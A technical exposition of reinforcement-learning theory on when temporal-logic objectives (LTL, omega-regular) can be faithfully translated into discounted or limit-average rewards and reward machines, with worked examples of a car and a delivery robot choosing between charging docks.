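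### One label-only machine for every environment

That two-state machine works because it can recognise a particular transition. A label-only machine receives much less information. If b is the only proposition, its input at each step is just "b" or "no b".

Alur and colleagues proved that for every label-only reward machine with limit-average reward, there is an environment in which some reward-optimal policy doesn't maximise the probability of satisfying G F b, that is, of seeing b infinitely often. Their proof examines the machine's cycles, which are sequences of internal states that return to their starting state without repeating any other state. A cycle is positive if the machine reads b at every step and negative if it never reads b. The average reward of a cycle is the total reward for going round once, divided by the number of steps.

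In a faithful machine, every positive cycle must have a higher average than every negative one. To see why, take any positive cycle and any negative cycle, and build an environment in which the agent makes a single choice at the start. One action produces the labels that drive the machine into the positive cycle and keep it there, and the other does the same for the negative cycle. The first action satisfies G F b with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, so the first must have the higher average. A finite machine has only finitely many cycles, so there is some smallest gap ε > 0 between the positive and the negative averages. (As before, assume that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.)

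The next step is to make b occur rarely but infinitely often. Every finite machine has a group of internal states that it can't leave and in which it can reach any state from any other. If the machine starts in this group and receives only "no b", an internal state eventually repeats, which gives a negative cycle C₋ with k steps. From a state on this cycle, a single b followed by suitable labels returns the machine to that state. This gives a second loop C with k′ steps and at least one b.

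Now let the machine go round C₋ m times, then round C once, and repeat this pattern forever. The objective is satisfied, because b returns in every round. But if A stands for the average reward of a cycle, the average of the whole pattern is

(mk · A(C₋) + k′ · A(C)) / (mk + k′) ≤ A(C₋) + k′/(mk + k′).

The last term tends to 0 as m grows, so it is at most ε/2 for large enough m. The pattern's average is then at least ε/2 below that of any positive cycle.

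Suppose one action leads to the rare-b pattern for certain, and the other leads to a positive cycle with probability p and otherwise to a dead end where b is never true. If p is below 1 but close enough to it, the second action still has the higher average reward, even though it satisfies the objective only with probability p and the first action satisfies it with probability 1.

The simplest label-only machine has one internal state and gives a reward of 1 for every b. If b is true once every 100 steps, the average reward is 0.01 and the satisfaction probability is 1. If there is instead an even chance that b is true at every step or never again, both are 0.5. Maximising average reward therefore means choosing the even chance, or any gamble of this kind whose probability of success exceeds 1%.

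A machine with more memory can avoid this failure when b recurs often enough. Suppose it counts the steps since the last b and gives a reward of 1 for that step and the 99 steps after it. An agent that sees b every 100 steps then has an average of 1, so the gamble no longer offers a higher average. But if b is true only once every 10,000 steps, the average is again 0.01. However many steps the machine rewards after each b, the next b can take longer to arrive.

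The machine for reachability avoids this problem because the first b satisfies the objective. From then on, the machine can give a reward of 1 at every step, even if b is never true again, so it has a negative cycle that gives as much reward as a positive one. A machine for G F b can't have such a cycle, because after any number of b's the agent may still end up somewhere b never recurs.

### How much each result rules out

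The two proofs order their quantifiers differently. The petrol-station proof fixes one environment and shows that no reward function works in it. The proof about labels fixes the machine first, then chooses an environment in which it fails, including the number of states. For example, the machine that gives reward for 100 steps fails on a loop with more than 200 states, because one b per loop then earns an average below 0.5. A designer who knew that the environment had only 50 states wouldn't have to worry about such loops, although random transitions can produce long gaps between b's even in a small environment.

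Alur and colleagues therefore leave open whether a designer could build a different label-only machine for each combination of states, actions, initial state and labels. They also listed as an open problem whether every LTL objective has a faithful translation into a limit-average machine that reads full transitions. A later proof showed that every LTL objective does, using a machine with both memory and access to full transitions, so neither counterexample applies.

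| Kind of limit-average reward | "Exactly once" | "Infinitely often" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function without memory | impossible, even if P is known | impossible in general if P is unknown |
| One label-only machine for all environments | possible | impossible |
| Machine reading full transitions, built for the given states and actions | possible | possible |

### Which tasks memoryless rewards can express

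The petrol-station result resembles research on the "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximising a sum of rewards can capture every goal. Researchers usually study this hypothesis with Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current transition and so have no memory. However, they do not ask whether a faithful translation exists.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, considered three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of finite runs. They used discounted reward and assumed that the designer knows the environment. For each definition, they found tasks that no Markovian reward expresses. In one example, there are two states with two actions each, and the acceptable policies are the two that choose different actions in the two states. If both policies are optimal, both actions are optimal in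 each state, so the two unacceptable policies, which choose the same action in both states, are also optimal.

This example doesn't rule out a faithful reward. A reward is faithful if every policy that is optimal for it is acceptable, so it can make just one of the acceptable policies optimal. Abel and colleagues also require every acceptable policy to be optimal. In their grid task "always move in the same direction", a reward for always moving left would be faithful, but it wouldn't express the task in their sense.

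Their negative results also arise outside contrived cases. They drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some sets had no suitable reward. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time or reports that none exists, but it needs the transition probabilities. They also prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, which is closer to the problem of unknown P.

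Skalse and Abate characterise exactly which sets of memoryless policies can be the optimal set of some discounted Markovian reward. Each state must have a non-empty set of permitted actions, and the optimal policies must be exactly those that use only permitted actions. This explains the two-state example, since permitting both actions in both states also permits every combination of them. Any single deterministic memoryless policy can therefore be made uniquely optimal, by giving a reward of 0 for following it and −1 for deviating. Skalse and Abate consider this notion of a task too easy to satisfy and mostly ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly, since training often ends with a policy that is not optimal.

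They also study "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does, such as "always be able to return to the start". For each environment, some reward expresses such a task, but no single reward does so in all environments unless the task doesn't really depend on the transition probabilities. A faithful translation also requires a single reward that works in every environment, but modal tasks differ from LTL formulas, which describe only what happens along a run.

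Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective by the rankings of policies that each can produce. Discounted rewards, limit-average rewards and LTL each turned out to miss some rankings that the other two can produce:

- Discounted values change continuously with the policy, so they can't reproduce the sudden jumps that LTL and limit averages allow.
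- LTL gives each run a value of either 0 or 1, so in a deterministic environment it can't rank three deterministic policies strictly.
- Limit averages ignore differences that are confined to the early steps of a run, as they ignore the car's single visit.

Faithfulness concerns only the top of the ranking, so these results don't decide whether faithful translations exist. LTL's inability to rank three policies doesn't rule out a reward that selects the best one. Subramani and colleagues also restrict the comparison to memoryless policies, because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only those. This restriction changes the result for the petrol station example. Every memoryless policy for the car satisfies the objective with probability 0, so the correct ranking is a tie, which a constant reward expresses.

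## Reward schemes that are faithful only beyond an unknown threshold

Between 2014 and 2020, several groups published general translations from temporal logic to rewards. The earliest ones can favour the wrong policy whatever parameters the designer chooses. The later ones are provably faithful in each environment for every parameter value close enough to 1. How close depends on P, so a designer who doesn't know P can't tell whether a given value is close enough.

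### Rewards taken directly from the automaton

Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues proposed the first of these rewards in 2014, for objectives that some policy can satisfy with probability 1. They form the product of the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton and pick one of the automaton's pairs. The agent gets a positive reward for each transition that the pair requires infinitely often, and a penalty for each transition that it permits only finitely often. They claimed that for some pair, a large enough penalty and a discount factor close enough to 1 would make every reward-optimal policy satisfy the objective with probability 1. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Hahn, Perez and colleagues refuted this with two small examples.

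In one example, four cells form a square and the agent starts in a corner. It can rest, or it can go, which takes it to one of the two neighbouring cells at random. The objective is to eventually stay forever in either cell next to the start, without ever entering the far corner. Going once and then resting satisfies it with probability 1. But the automaton has a separate pair for each of the two good cells, and the designer has to pick a pair in advance. An agent rewarded for one cell goes again if it lands in the other, and then either returns to the start or enters the forbidden corner. If both directions are equally likely, its probability x of succeeding satisfies x = 1/2 + 1/4 · x, so x is only 2/3.

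The other example has a single pair and no penalties. One action guarantees the objective and another is a gamble. The policy with the highest average reward takes the gamble whenever its better outcome has a probability above 1/2, and discounting with γ close to 1 leads to the same choice. The label-only machine that gave a reward of 1 for every b failed in the same way, because frequent accepting transitions can yield a higher average reward than guaranteed ones.

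In 2018, Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig and colleagues based a reward on a Büchi automaton instead, which avoids choosing between pairs. Alur and colleagues describe this approach as giving the agent a fixed positive reward whenever it reaches an accepting state and 0 otherwise, and note that it is not always faithful with a discount factor below 1. Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also warn that it may miss a policy that satisfies the objective with probability 1. *Mungojerrie* (2021) describes a tool for this kind of learning with several built-in reward schemes and notes that one of them may produce suboptimal strategies.

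### Ending the run at random after accepting transitions

Hahn and colleagues' own scheme uses a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which has an initial part with no accepting transitions and a deterministic part that contains all of them. The agent decides when to jump from the first part to the second and where to land. In the square, it can wait until it sees which good cell it has reached before committing to stay there. Suitable automata of this kind are good for MDPs, so leaving these choices to the agent does not lower the maximum probability of satisfying the objective.

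The other change is to the environment. Hahn and colleagues add a target state t, which the agent can't leave, and choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. Each accepting transition now leads to t with probability 1 − ζ and otherwise proceeds as before. The agent maximises the probability of reaching t, which is the same as maximising limit-average reward with a reward of 1 for each step in t. Simulating this change only requires tossing a biased coin at each accepting transition, so it can be done without knowing P.

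A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, because the chance of avoiding t through n accepting transitions is ζⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. A run with only finitely many accepting transitions should never reach t, but each of those transitions can send it there with probability 1 − ζ. This error becomes less likely as ζ approaches 1.

### Why some ζ below 1 is enough

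Under a deterministic memoryless policy σ on the product, almost every run settles into an end component. The policy's satisfaction probability, a(σ), is the probability that this component contains an accepting transition. The surrogate value, p(σ), is the probability that σ reaches t in the altered environment.

Every run that would have satisfied the objective still reaches t, so p(σ) is at least a(σ). The difference comes from runs that reach t before settling and would otherwise have failed. If a run makes k accepting transitions before it settles, the chance that at least one of them leads to t is 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). Writing f(σ) for the expected number of accepting transitions before settling, this gives

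a(σ) ≤ p(σ) ≤ a(σ) + (1 − ζ) f(σ).

A finite product has finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. Let f_max be the largest f(σ) among them, from any starting state, and let δ be the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If (1 − ζ) f_max < δ, a suboptimal policy σ has a surrogate value below a(σ) + δ, which is at most the best satisfaction probability. An optimal policy's surrogate value is at least the best satisfaction probability, so no suboptimal policy can maximise the surrogate value. Every ζ above 1 − δ/f_max is therefore faithful for this environment.

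There is no threshold if some policy satisfies the objective with probability 1. That policy's surrogate value is then 1 for every ζ, while any policy that can settle into a rejecting end component has a value below 1. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) restates both results for any Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs. Even ζ = 0.5 is therefore faithful for objectives the designer knows can be achieved with certainty.

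A learner may still be unable to distinguish a policy that eventually fails from one that succeeds. If a policy makes 20 accepting transitions before it fails, its surrogate value at ζ = 0.5 is 1 − 0.5²⁰, or about 0.999999. Hahn and colleagues tested a case like this with two chains of states, one with accepting transitions throughout but a rejecting loop at the end, and the other with no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting loop. For small ζ, Q-learning rated the two chains equally good after 20,000 episodes. The estimate for the chain ending in the rejecting loop fell as ζ rose and reached its true value of 0 at ζ = 0.9999.

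A policy that always takes an action with the highest learned value can still fail. Suppose a state has an accepting loop and a non-accepting loop. Both actions have value 1, because the agent can always take the accepting loop later, but a policy that takes the non-accepting loop forever never reaches t. Hahn and colleagues' software therefore chooses at random among the actions with the highest value. They ran it on 21 small models, and in 19 of them the objective was achievable with probability 1. Those results are little evidence of how hard it is to choose ζ when a threshold does exist.

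### A dock at the top of the stairs

Suppose the delivery robot must visit a charger infinitely often and can choose between two docks. Option A is a dock in a distant room. The robot reaches it with probability p = 0.9 and can then charge forever, but otherwise falls into the stairwell on the way. Option B is a dock at the top of the stairs. The robot can use it repeatedly, but after each visit it falls with probability ε = 0.001.

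Option A satisfies the objective with probability 0.9. Option B satisfies it with probability 0, because the robot is certain to fall eventually.

A's surrogate value is 0.9 for every ζ. For B, let v be the surrogate value at the moment of a visit. The run moves to t with probability 1 − ζ. Otherwise, the robot survives with probability 1 − ε and is back where it started. So v = (1 − ζ) + ζ(1 − ε)v, which gives

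v = (1 − ζ) / (1 − ζ(1 − ε)).

A has the higher surrogate value when v < p. Multiplying out gives 1 − p < ζ(1 − p(1 − ε)), and therefore

ζ > (1 − p) / (1 − p(1 − ε)).

For p = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.1/0.1009, or about 0.9911. At ζ = 0.99, dock B has a surrogate value of 0.910, so the agent chooses B, where it is certain to fall eventually.

| ε | ζ must exceed | B's surrogate value at ζ = 0.99 | B's surrogate value at ζ = 0.999 |
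|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5263 | 0.092 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.9174 | 0.503 | 0.091 |
| 0.001 | 0.9911 | 0.910 | 0.500 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9991 | 0.990 | 0.909 |

The threshold tends to 1 as ε tends to 0, so every fixed ζ fails for some ε. All the rows have the same support, so knowing which transitions are possible doesn't help. As ε shrinks, B's surrogate value approaches 1 smoothly, but its probability of satisfying the objective stays at 0 until ε is exactly 0, when it jumps to 1 and B becomes the right choice.

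The general proof gives a stricter threshold. Here δ is 0.9 and B makes 1/ε = 1,000 visits on average before the robot falls, so the sufficient condition is ζ > 1 − 0.9/1,000 = 0.9991, which is about ten times closer to 1 than necessary.

### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues keep the product unchanged and make the discount factor depend on the state. Accepting states give a reward of 1 − γ_B and have discount factor γ_B, while all other states give no reward and have a discount factor γ much closer to 1. If γ were 1, a run that visits accepting states b times would have a total reward of 1 − γ_Bᵇ, which is the probability that at least one of b coin tosses leads to t when ζ = γ_B. The scheme is therefore the ζ construction with a small additional discount on steps from non-accepting states.

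This discount is meant to make learning reliable. Q-learning repeatedly replaces its estimate for an action with the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next state. Without discounting, an initial estimate of 1 in a loop with no rewards never changes, even if the agent has no chance of success there. With γ below 1, the update leaves only the correct values unchanged.

The additional discount also lowers the value of successful runs, so it has to be small. If a run visits an accepting state every n steps, its value v at a visit satisfies v = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ⁻¹ v, which gives

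v = (1 − γ_B) / (1 − γ_B γⁿ⁻¹).

Bozkurt and colleagues set γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 in their experiments. A run with an accepting visit every 100 steps has a value of 0.911, and a run with one every 1,000 steps has a value of 0.504, although both satisfy the objective. If both discount factors were 0.99, the first run would have a value of only 0.016.

They prove that each policy's value converges to its satisfaction probability if γ tends to 1 and (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) tends to 0, for example with 1 − γ_B = √(1 − γ). The discount factor γ_B has to approach 1 so that runs that eventually fail earn little before they do, and γ has to approach 1 faster so that successful runs lose little to discounting between visits to accepting states. Since there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies, the one with the highest value also maximizes the satisfaction probability once every policy's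 value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half of the smallest gap between two distinct satisfaction probabilities. As with ζ, this gap depends on P.

One of their tests was a small grid in which the robot moves as intended with probability 0.8 and slips sideways otherwise. It had to reach a safe cell and stay there while avoiding unsafe ones. The shortest route carried a 20% risk of entering an unsafe cell, and after 100,000 episodes the learned policy took a longer route that was almost surely safe. In the example with two docks, however, the same parameters would favor the wrong dock, because the one at the top of the stairs would be worth about 0.91 and the distant one at most 0.9.

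Alur and colleagues' method for merging discount factors turns this scheme into ordinary discounted reward with a single factor, here 0.99999. It does this by ending the run with probability about 1% at each accepting state. This gives a step-wise sampling-based reduction for each γ, which is faithful once γ exceeds a threshold that depends on P.

### A reward at every accepting transition

In the ζ construction, the agent receives no reward until it reaches t, which takes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions on average. At ζ = 0.999 that is 1,000 transitions, so choosing a very large ζ as a precaution makes learning slow. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) shortens the wait by giving a reward of 1 at every accepting transition, while still ending the run with probability 1 − ζ each time.

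This doesn't change the ranking of policies. A run can reach t only once, and each accepting transition leads there with the same probability, so

probability of reaching t = (1 − ζ) × expected number of accepting transitions.

At ζ = 0.999, the distant dock yields a total reward of 900 on average and the dock at the top of the stairs about 500, compared with surrogate values of 0.9 and 0.5. The designer can also leave the environment unchanged and multiply all later rewards by ζ after each accepting transition, so that the rewards are 1, ζ, ζ² and so on. This scheme needs one parameter, while Bozkurt and colleagues use two. But the threshold for ζ is the same, and Q-learning can again get stuck on wrong estimates in loops without rewards, because the steps between rewards are not discounted.

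Other schemes with the same kind of guarantee change when the agent earns rewards. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, use automata with several accepting sets and reward the agent for entering a set it has not visited recently. They too prove that the method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is "sufficiently close to one".

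### What the designer would have to know

The condition (1 − ζ) f_max < δ contains two unknown quantities, so the designer needs an upper bound on the expected number of accepting transitions a run makes before settling and a lower bound on the gap between the best policy and the next best. Someone who knows P can compute both, but could also compute the optimal policy directly.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, give explicit rules for a generalisation of the two-discount scheme. Their reward for an accepting visit can grow with the number of earlier visits, up to a maximum U, and the discount factor at that visit is 1 minus the reward. The growth keeps rewards low for runs that make a few accepting visits and then fail. With a constant reward, the scheme is the one from Bozkurt and colleagues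 with γ_B = 1 − U. The rules are

U = 1/C₀ and γ = 1 − 1/(C₀N + C₁),

where C₀ is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles, C₁ is the expected number of non-accepting states that a successful run visits before settling, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. In one of their grids, C₀ and C₁ are about 10 and N is 1, which gives U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. In their experiments on this grid, learning failed with U = 0.5 or with γ = 0.9, while more cautious values than the rules require did no harm.

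These rules assume that δ is about 0.5. For the two docks, C₀ is 1,000, so U is 0.001 and ζ is 0.999. This value of ζ is safe when the distant dock succeeds with probability 0.9. If that probability were 0.4, the distant dock would still be the better choice, but the dock at the top of the stairs would have a surrogate value of 0.5, and the threshold for ζ would rise to about 0.9993.

Shao and Kwiatkowska also state that if the designer knows only the number of states |S| and the smallest non-zero probability p_min, then |S|/p_min is an upper bound on C₀ and C₁. This is not always true. A counterexample is a row of 20 accepting states followed by a dead end. From each accepting state, the agent moves forward with probability 1/2 and otherwise returns to the first. It reaches the dead end only after 20 forward moves in a row, which takes about 2.1 million visits to accepting states on average.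 With 21 states and p_min = 1/2, their bound would be 42.

A valid bound exists, but it is exponential. In a product with n states, a run that has not settled can settle within n steps along some path with probability at least p_minⁿ. The expected time to settle is therefore at most n/p_minⁿ, which is about 44 million steps for the row of 20.

Even this bound doesn't determine a faithful ζ, because p_min and the number of states put no lower limit on δ. Suppose one route leads to a permanent dock with probability 0.5. Another passes a charger once and then leads to a permanent dock with probability 0.49. The second route has a surrogate value of (1 − ζ) + 0.49ζ, so ζ must exceed 0.5/0.51, or about 0.980. If 0.49 becomes 0.4999, the threshold rises to 0.9998, although p_min has hardly changed. However, p_min and the number of states do provide a tolerance. If (1 − ζ) f_max is at most 0.01,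 every policy that maximises the surrogate value has a satisfaction probability within 0.01 of the best.

Exact faithfulness requires further information, such as a whole number m for which every transition probability is a multiple of 1/m. Satisfaction probabilities are then fractions with denominators of at most (2m)ⁿ, so two different ones are at least (2m)⁻²ⁿ apart. For the two docks, with n = 4 product states and m = 1,000, this guarantees that ζ is faithful within about 10⁻³⁹ of 1, although the true threshold is 0.0089 away from 1.

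### Bounds on the Blackwell discount factor

Grand-Clément and Petrik make the same kind of assumption in their bound on the Blackwell discount factor. If γ is above an environment's Blackwell discount factor, any faithful limit-average reward, including the one for reaching t, is also faithful as a discounted reward in that environment.

They distinguish the Blackwell discount factor from an older threshold that other researchers have often confused with it. In their example, an agent chooses between three actions worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is optimal for every γ from 1/2 upwards, so the older threshold is 1/2. But at γ = 3/4 the third action is also worth 1, and it is not optimal as γ approaches 1. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. Faithfulness requires every reward-optimal policy to be right, so it needs this stricter threshold.

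The example also shows that a larger γ is not always better. The first action is optimal when γ is below 1/4, worse than the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and optimal again above 1/2. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that the ranking of two policies can switch any number of times as γ increases. A designer who gets a good policy at one discount factor therefore can't conclude that a slightly larger one will also give a good policy.

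Their upper bound comes from the polynomials behind these crossings. Suppose that all probabilities and rewards are multiples of 1/m. Two policies have equal value where a certain polynomial in γ is zero, and after multiplication by a power of m, its coefficients are whole numbers. The polynomial is also zero at γ = 1. Different roots of such a polynomial can't be arbitrarily close together, so the last crossing below 1 must keep a minimum distance from 1. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore below 1 − η, where

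η = 1 / (2 N^(N/2+2) (L + 1)^N), with N = 2|S| − 1 and L = 2|S| · r · m^(2|S|) · 4^|S|,

and r/m is the largest possible size of a reward.

The earlier example of choosing between a quick and a slow action, with p = 0.9 and q = 0.01, has four states and m = 100. For these values the formula gives η ≈ 10⁻¹⁵⁴, while the true threshold is about 0.001 below 1. Linear programming can still find an optimal policy in polynomial time with a discount factor this close to 1 if P is available, because the number of digits in η grows only polynomially, but such a discount factor is useless for an agent that learns by trial and error. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) also covers two-player games, where a threshold that is safe for every MDP obtained by fixing one player's policy is also safe for the game.

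### The order of the quantifiers

The guarantees for these schemes seem to contradict the theorem that no discounted reward machine is faithful for reachability. They don't, because the two statements have different quantifier orders:

for every P, there is a threshold below 1 such that every larger parameter is faithful;

for every reward machine and every γ < 1, there is a P for which they are not faithful.

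In the choice between the quick and the slow action, for example, each environment has its own threshold for γ, but no γ below 1 exceeds all of them. Alur and colleagues therefore describe the schemes from Hahn and Bozkurt as families of reductions, with one member for each parameter value. If the designer could narrow P to a finite list of candidates, a value above the largest of their thresholds would work for every candidate. Without such a list, practitioners usually pick a large default value. They can also raise the parameter during learning, which gives a guarantee only in the limit.

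The theorem about discounted reward doesn't apply directly to the ζ construction, which uses limit-average reward in an altered environment. The example of the two docks does rule out a single ζ that works for all P, but it doesn't rule out limit-average rewards of a different design. In 2021, Alur and colleagues knew of no reduction from LTL to rewards that was independent of P, even if the reduction could alter the environment, and they listed whether one exists as an open problem.

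## An average-reward machine that works for all transition probabilities

A reduction that is independent of P does exist for limit-average reward, and it can leave the environment unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Xuan-Bach Le, Dominik Wagner, Leon Witzman, Alexander Rabinovich and Luke Ong proved in 2024 that every ω-regular objective has a faithful translation into a limit-average reward machine:

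for all S, A, s₀, L and φ, there is a reward machine R such that, for every P, Π_opt(M, R) ⊆ Π_opt(M, φ).

The machine here does not depend on P, whereas the thresholds for ζ and γ could. The theorem answers the question about LTL and limit-average reward machines that Alur and colleagues left open, and Kazemi and colleagues also credit it with this. It also answers the question about altered environments, because the product of an environment and a reward machine is a step-wise sampling-based reduction to an ordinary reward function.

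The machine collects information that the designer lacks by recording which transitions have occurred so far, and it bases the rewards on this record. Completing the record can take a long time, but a finite delay does not affect a limit average.

### Why rewarding every accepting component fails

The construction is easier to follow if we assume the designer knows the support of P but not the probabilities themselves. The designer can then find all end components in the product of the environment with a deterministic Rabin automaton. Since success means settling into an accepting end component, an obvious reward is 1 for each step at a product state that belongs to at least one such component, and 0 elsewhere.

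A small example from Le and colleagues, recast here for the delivery robot, shows that this reward isn't faithful. This version has no stairwell and no randomness. In the hall, the robot can wait or go to the dock, and at the dock it can only return to the hall. The objective, G F charger, is to visit the dock infinitely often. The hall and the dock, with all three moves, form an accepting end component, so every step earns 1. A robot that waits in the hall forever therefore has an average reward of 1, the same as one that shuttles back and forth, but it never visits the dock. This is possible because the accepting component contains a smaller end component, waiting in the hall, that is not accepting.

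### One permitted action in each state

To rule this out, Le and colleagues use accepting simple end components, which are accepting end components with exactly one permitted action in each state. With probability 1, an agent that stays in one visits every state in it infinitely often, so it satisfies the objective. In the example, the only such component consists of going to the dock from the hall and returning from the dock.

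Every accepting end component contains a simple one. To find it, we pick a state x in the component from the set that the acceptance condition requires the run to visit infinitely often. In x we keep any one of the component's actions, and in every other state we keep one that has some chance of bringing the agent a step closer to x. We then discard the states that the agent can no longer reach from x. The agent can still return to x from every remaining state, so the result is an end component with one action per state. It is accepting because it contains x and only states from the original component.

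The designer now lists accepting simple components in order, so that every product state belonging to any such component is in at least one listed component. One component per product state is enough. If a state is in several listed components, the first one listed determines the prescribed action there.

The reward machine's internal states are the automaton's states and a sink, ⊥. It works as follows:

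- It gives a reward of 1 if it is not in ⊥ and the current product state is in a listed component. Otherwise it gives 0.
- If the agent takes any action other than the prescribed one in a listed component, the machine moves to ⊥ and stays there.
- In all other cases, it updates its state as the automaton would.

An agent that follows the prescribed actions either stays in its component or reaches a state where it switches to one higher on the list. Such switches can happen only finitely often, so the agent eventually stays in one component and satisfies the objective with probability 1. Any agent earns 1 per step from its first listed state until it deviates from the prescribed actions, and 0 from then on. Every run therefore has a long-run average reward of 0 or 1.

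For the car that should visit the petrol station exactly once, the only accepting simple component is doing laps with the count at one. The machine gives a reward of 1 for these laps and moves to ⊥ when the car turns into the station again. It is almost the same as the three-state machine described earlier.

### A machine that discovers the support

A designer who doesn't know the support can't tell which end components exist. The general machine therefore has internal states of the form (q, f, E), where q is the automaton's state, f is a status flag that is on (⊤) or off (⊥), and E is the set of product transitions that have occurred so far.

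For every possible set E, the designer lists the accepting simple components that the product would have if E were its entire support. An action can appear in a component only if E contains at least one of that action's transitions. The lists depend on the states, actions, labels and automaton but not on P, so the designer can fix them in advance.

The machine starts with the flag on and E empty. Suppose the agent takes action a in the product state (s, q) and transition e leads to (s′, q′). The machine gives a reward of 1 if the flag is on and (s, q) is in a component listed for the current E, and 0 otherwise. It then replaces q by q′ and updates the other two entries:

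| Situation | New flag | New set |
|---|---|---|
| e has not occurred before | on | E with e added |
| e is known and the flag is off | off | E |
| e is known, the flag is on, and a is not the action prescribed at (s, q) | off | E |
| e is known, the flag is on, and a is prescribed or (s, q) is in no listed component | on | E |

For example, the car might do a lap, visit the station, do three more laps and then make a forbidden second visit:

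| Step | Move | Visits before the move | New transition | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lap | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 2 | Turn into the station | 0 | yes | 0 |
| 3 | Return to the road | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 4 | Lap | 1 | yes | 0 |
| 5 | Lap | 1 | no | 1 |
| 6 | Lap | 1 | no | 1 |
| 7 | Turn into the station | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 8 | Return to the road | 2 | yes | 0 |
| 9 | Lap | 2 | yes | 0 |

The lap in step 4 is the first with a count of one. Once that lap is in E, the list contains an accepting simple component, and each further lap earns 1. If the car had kept doing laps instead of turning off in step 7, its average reward would have been 0.996 after 1,000 steps and would have approached 1. The turn in step 7 still earns 1 because the reward depends on the product state before the move. After that, the count stays above one, the car cannot reach an accepting component, and the rewards stay at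 0.

The flag is on throughout this run. The car can make its second visit only once, so that transition is always new. In the example with the hall and the dock, however, the flag is essential. Once the robot has made all three moves, waiting is a known transition that departs from the prescribed action. The next wait turns the flag off, and no new transitions remain to turn it on again.

### Components that only look closed

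Because E may be incomplete, the list can contain components that the real environment doesn't have. An example is the earlier choice between the distant dock, which is reached with probability 0.9, and the dock at the top of the stairs, where each visit is followed by a fall with probability 0.001.

After the robot has used the dock at the top of the stairs once without falling, E contains only the transition back to the same dock. This looks like an accepting simple component, so the robot earns 1 per step. When the robot falls, the machine adds the fall to E. The component is then no longer closed, so the machine removes it from the list, and the robot earns nothing at the bottom of the stairs. For any non-zero probability of falling, the robot eventually falls with probability 1, so the limit average is 0. If the robot can't fall, the limit average is 1. The distant dock has a limit average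 of 0.9 in each case, so the machine always ranks the docks correctly, with no parameter like ζ to choose.

Averages over a limited number of steps can still be misleading. Over the first 100 steps, the expected average is about 0.93 for the dock at the top of the stairs and 0.88 for the distant one. Over the first 1,000 steps, the expected averages are 0.63 and 0.90.

This example also shows why the general machine needs a flag instead of a permanent sink. Suppose the robot can walk back from the top of the stairs to the start and does so several times. A repeated departure is a known transition, so if it isn't the prescribed action, the flag turns off. If the robot then reaches the distant dock for the first time and stays there, it satisfies the objective, but with a permanent sink it would earn no reward. In the general machine, the new transition turns the flag back on. An agent can't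 keep resetting the flag this way forever, because there are only finitely many transitions to discover.

### The reward never exceeds the satisfaction probability

The proof of the theorem consists of two lemmas. Let reward(π) be the limit-average reward of policy π and sat(π) its satisfaction probability. According to the first lemma, for every P and every policy π,

reward(π) ≤ sat(π).

To prove this, consider a single run. E can only grow and there are finitely many transitions, so from some moment on it no longer changes. After that the flag can go off but never on again. There are three possibilities:

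- The flag is eventually off, and the rewards are 0 from then on.
- The flag stays on, but the run never enters a component listed for the final E. The rewards are again 0.
- The flag stays on and the run enters a listed component. It must then follow the prescribed actions forever, and every further step earns 1.

The average reward of each run therefore converges to 0 or 1, and reward(π) is the probability that it converges to 1.

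It remains to show that, with probability 1, a run with average 1 satisfies the objective. Such a run eventually stays in one listed component C and always takes the same action in each state. As in the earlier proof about end components, a transition with infinitely many chances to occur does so infinitely often, with probability 1. The run has therefore already seen every transition that its actions allow from the recurring states, and each of these transitions recurs. This rules out an exit from C that these actions allow but the run has not yet taken.

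The transitions in E connect every state of C to every other, so the run visits all of C infinitely often. C is therefore an accepting simple component of the true product, and the run satisfies the objective.

For instance, a robot at the top of the stairs can keep an average of 1 only if it never falls, which has probability 0.

### Every policy has a match that earns enough

The first lemma alone would not be enough, since a machine that always gives 0 satisfies it too. The second lemma is that for every P and every policy π, there is a policy π′ with

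sat(π) ≤ reward(π′).

The policy π′ copies π until the run reaches an accepting simple component of the true product. From then on, it takes the actions listed for the true support. This policy depends on the unknown support, but the lemma only requires that it exist.

Almost every run that satisfies the objective under π reaches such a state, because it visits every state of some accepting end component, which contains a simple accepting end component. The policies π and π′ behave identically until then, so they reach such a state with the same probability. The remaining step is to show that π′ has an average reward of 1 from then on.

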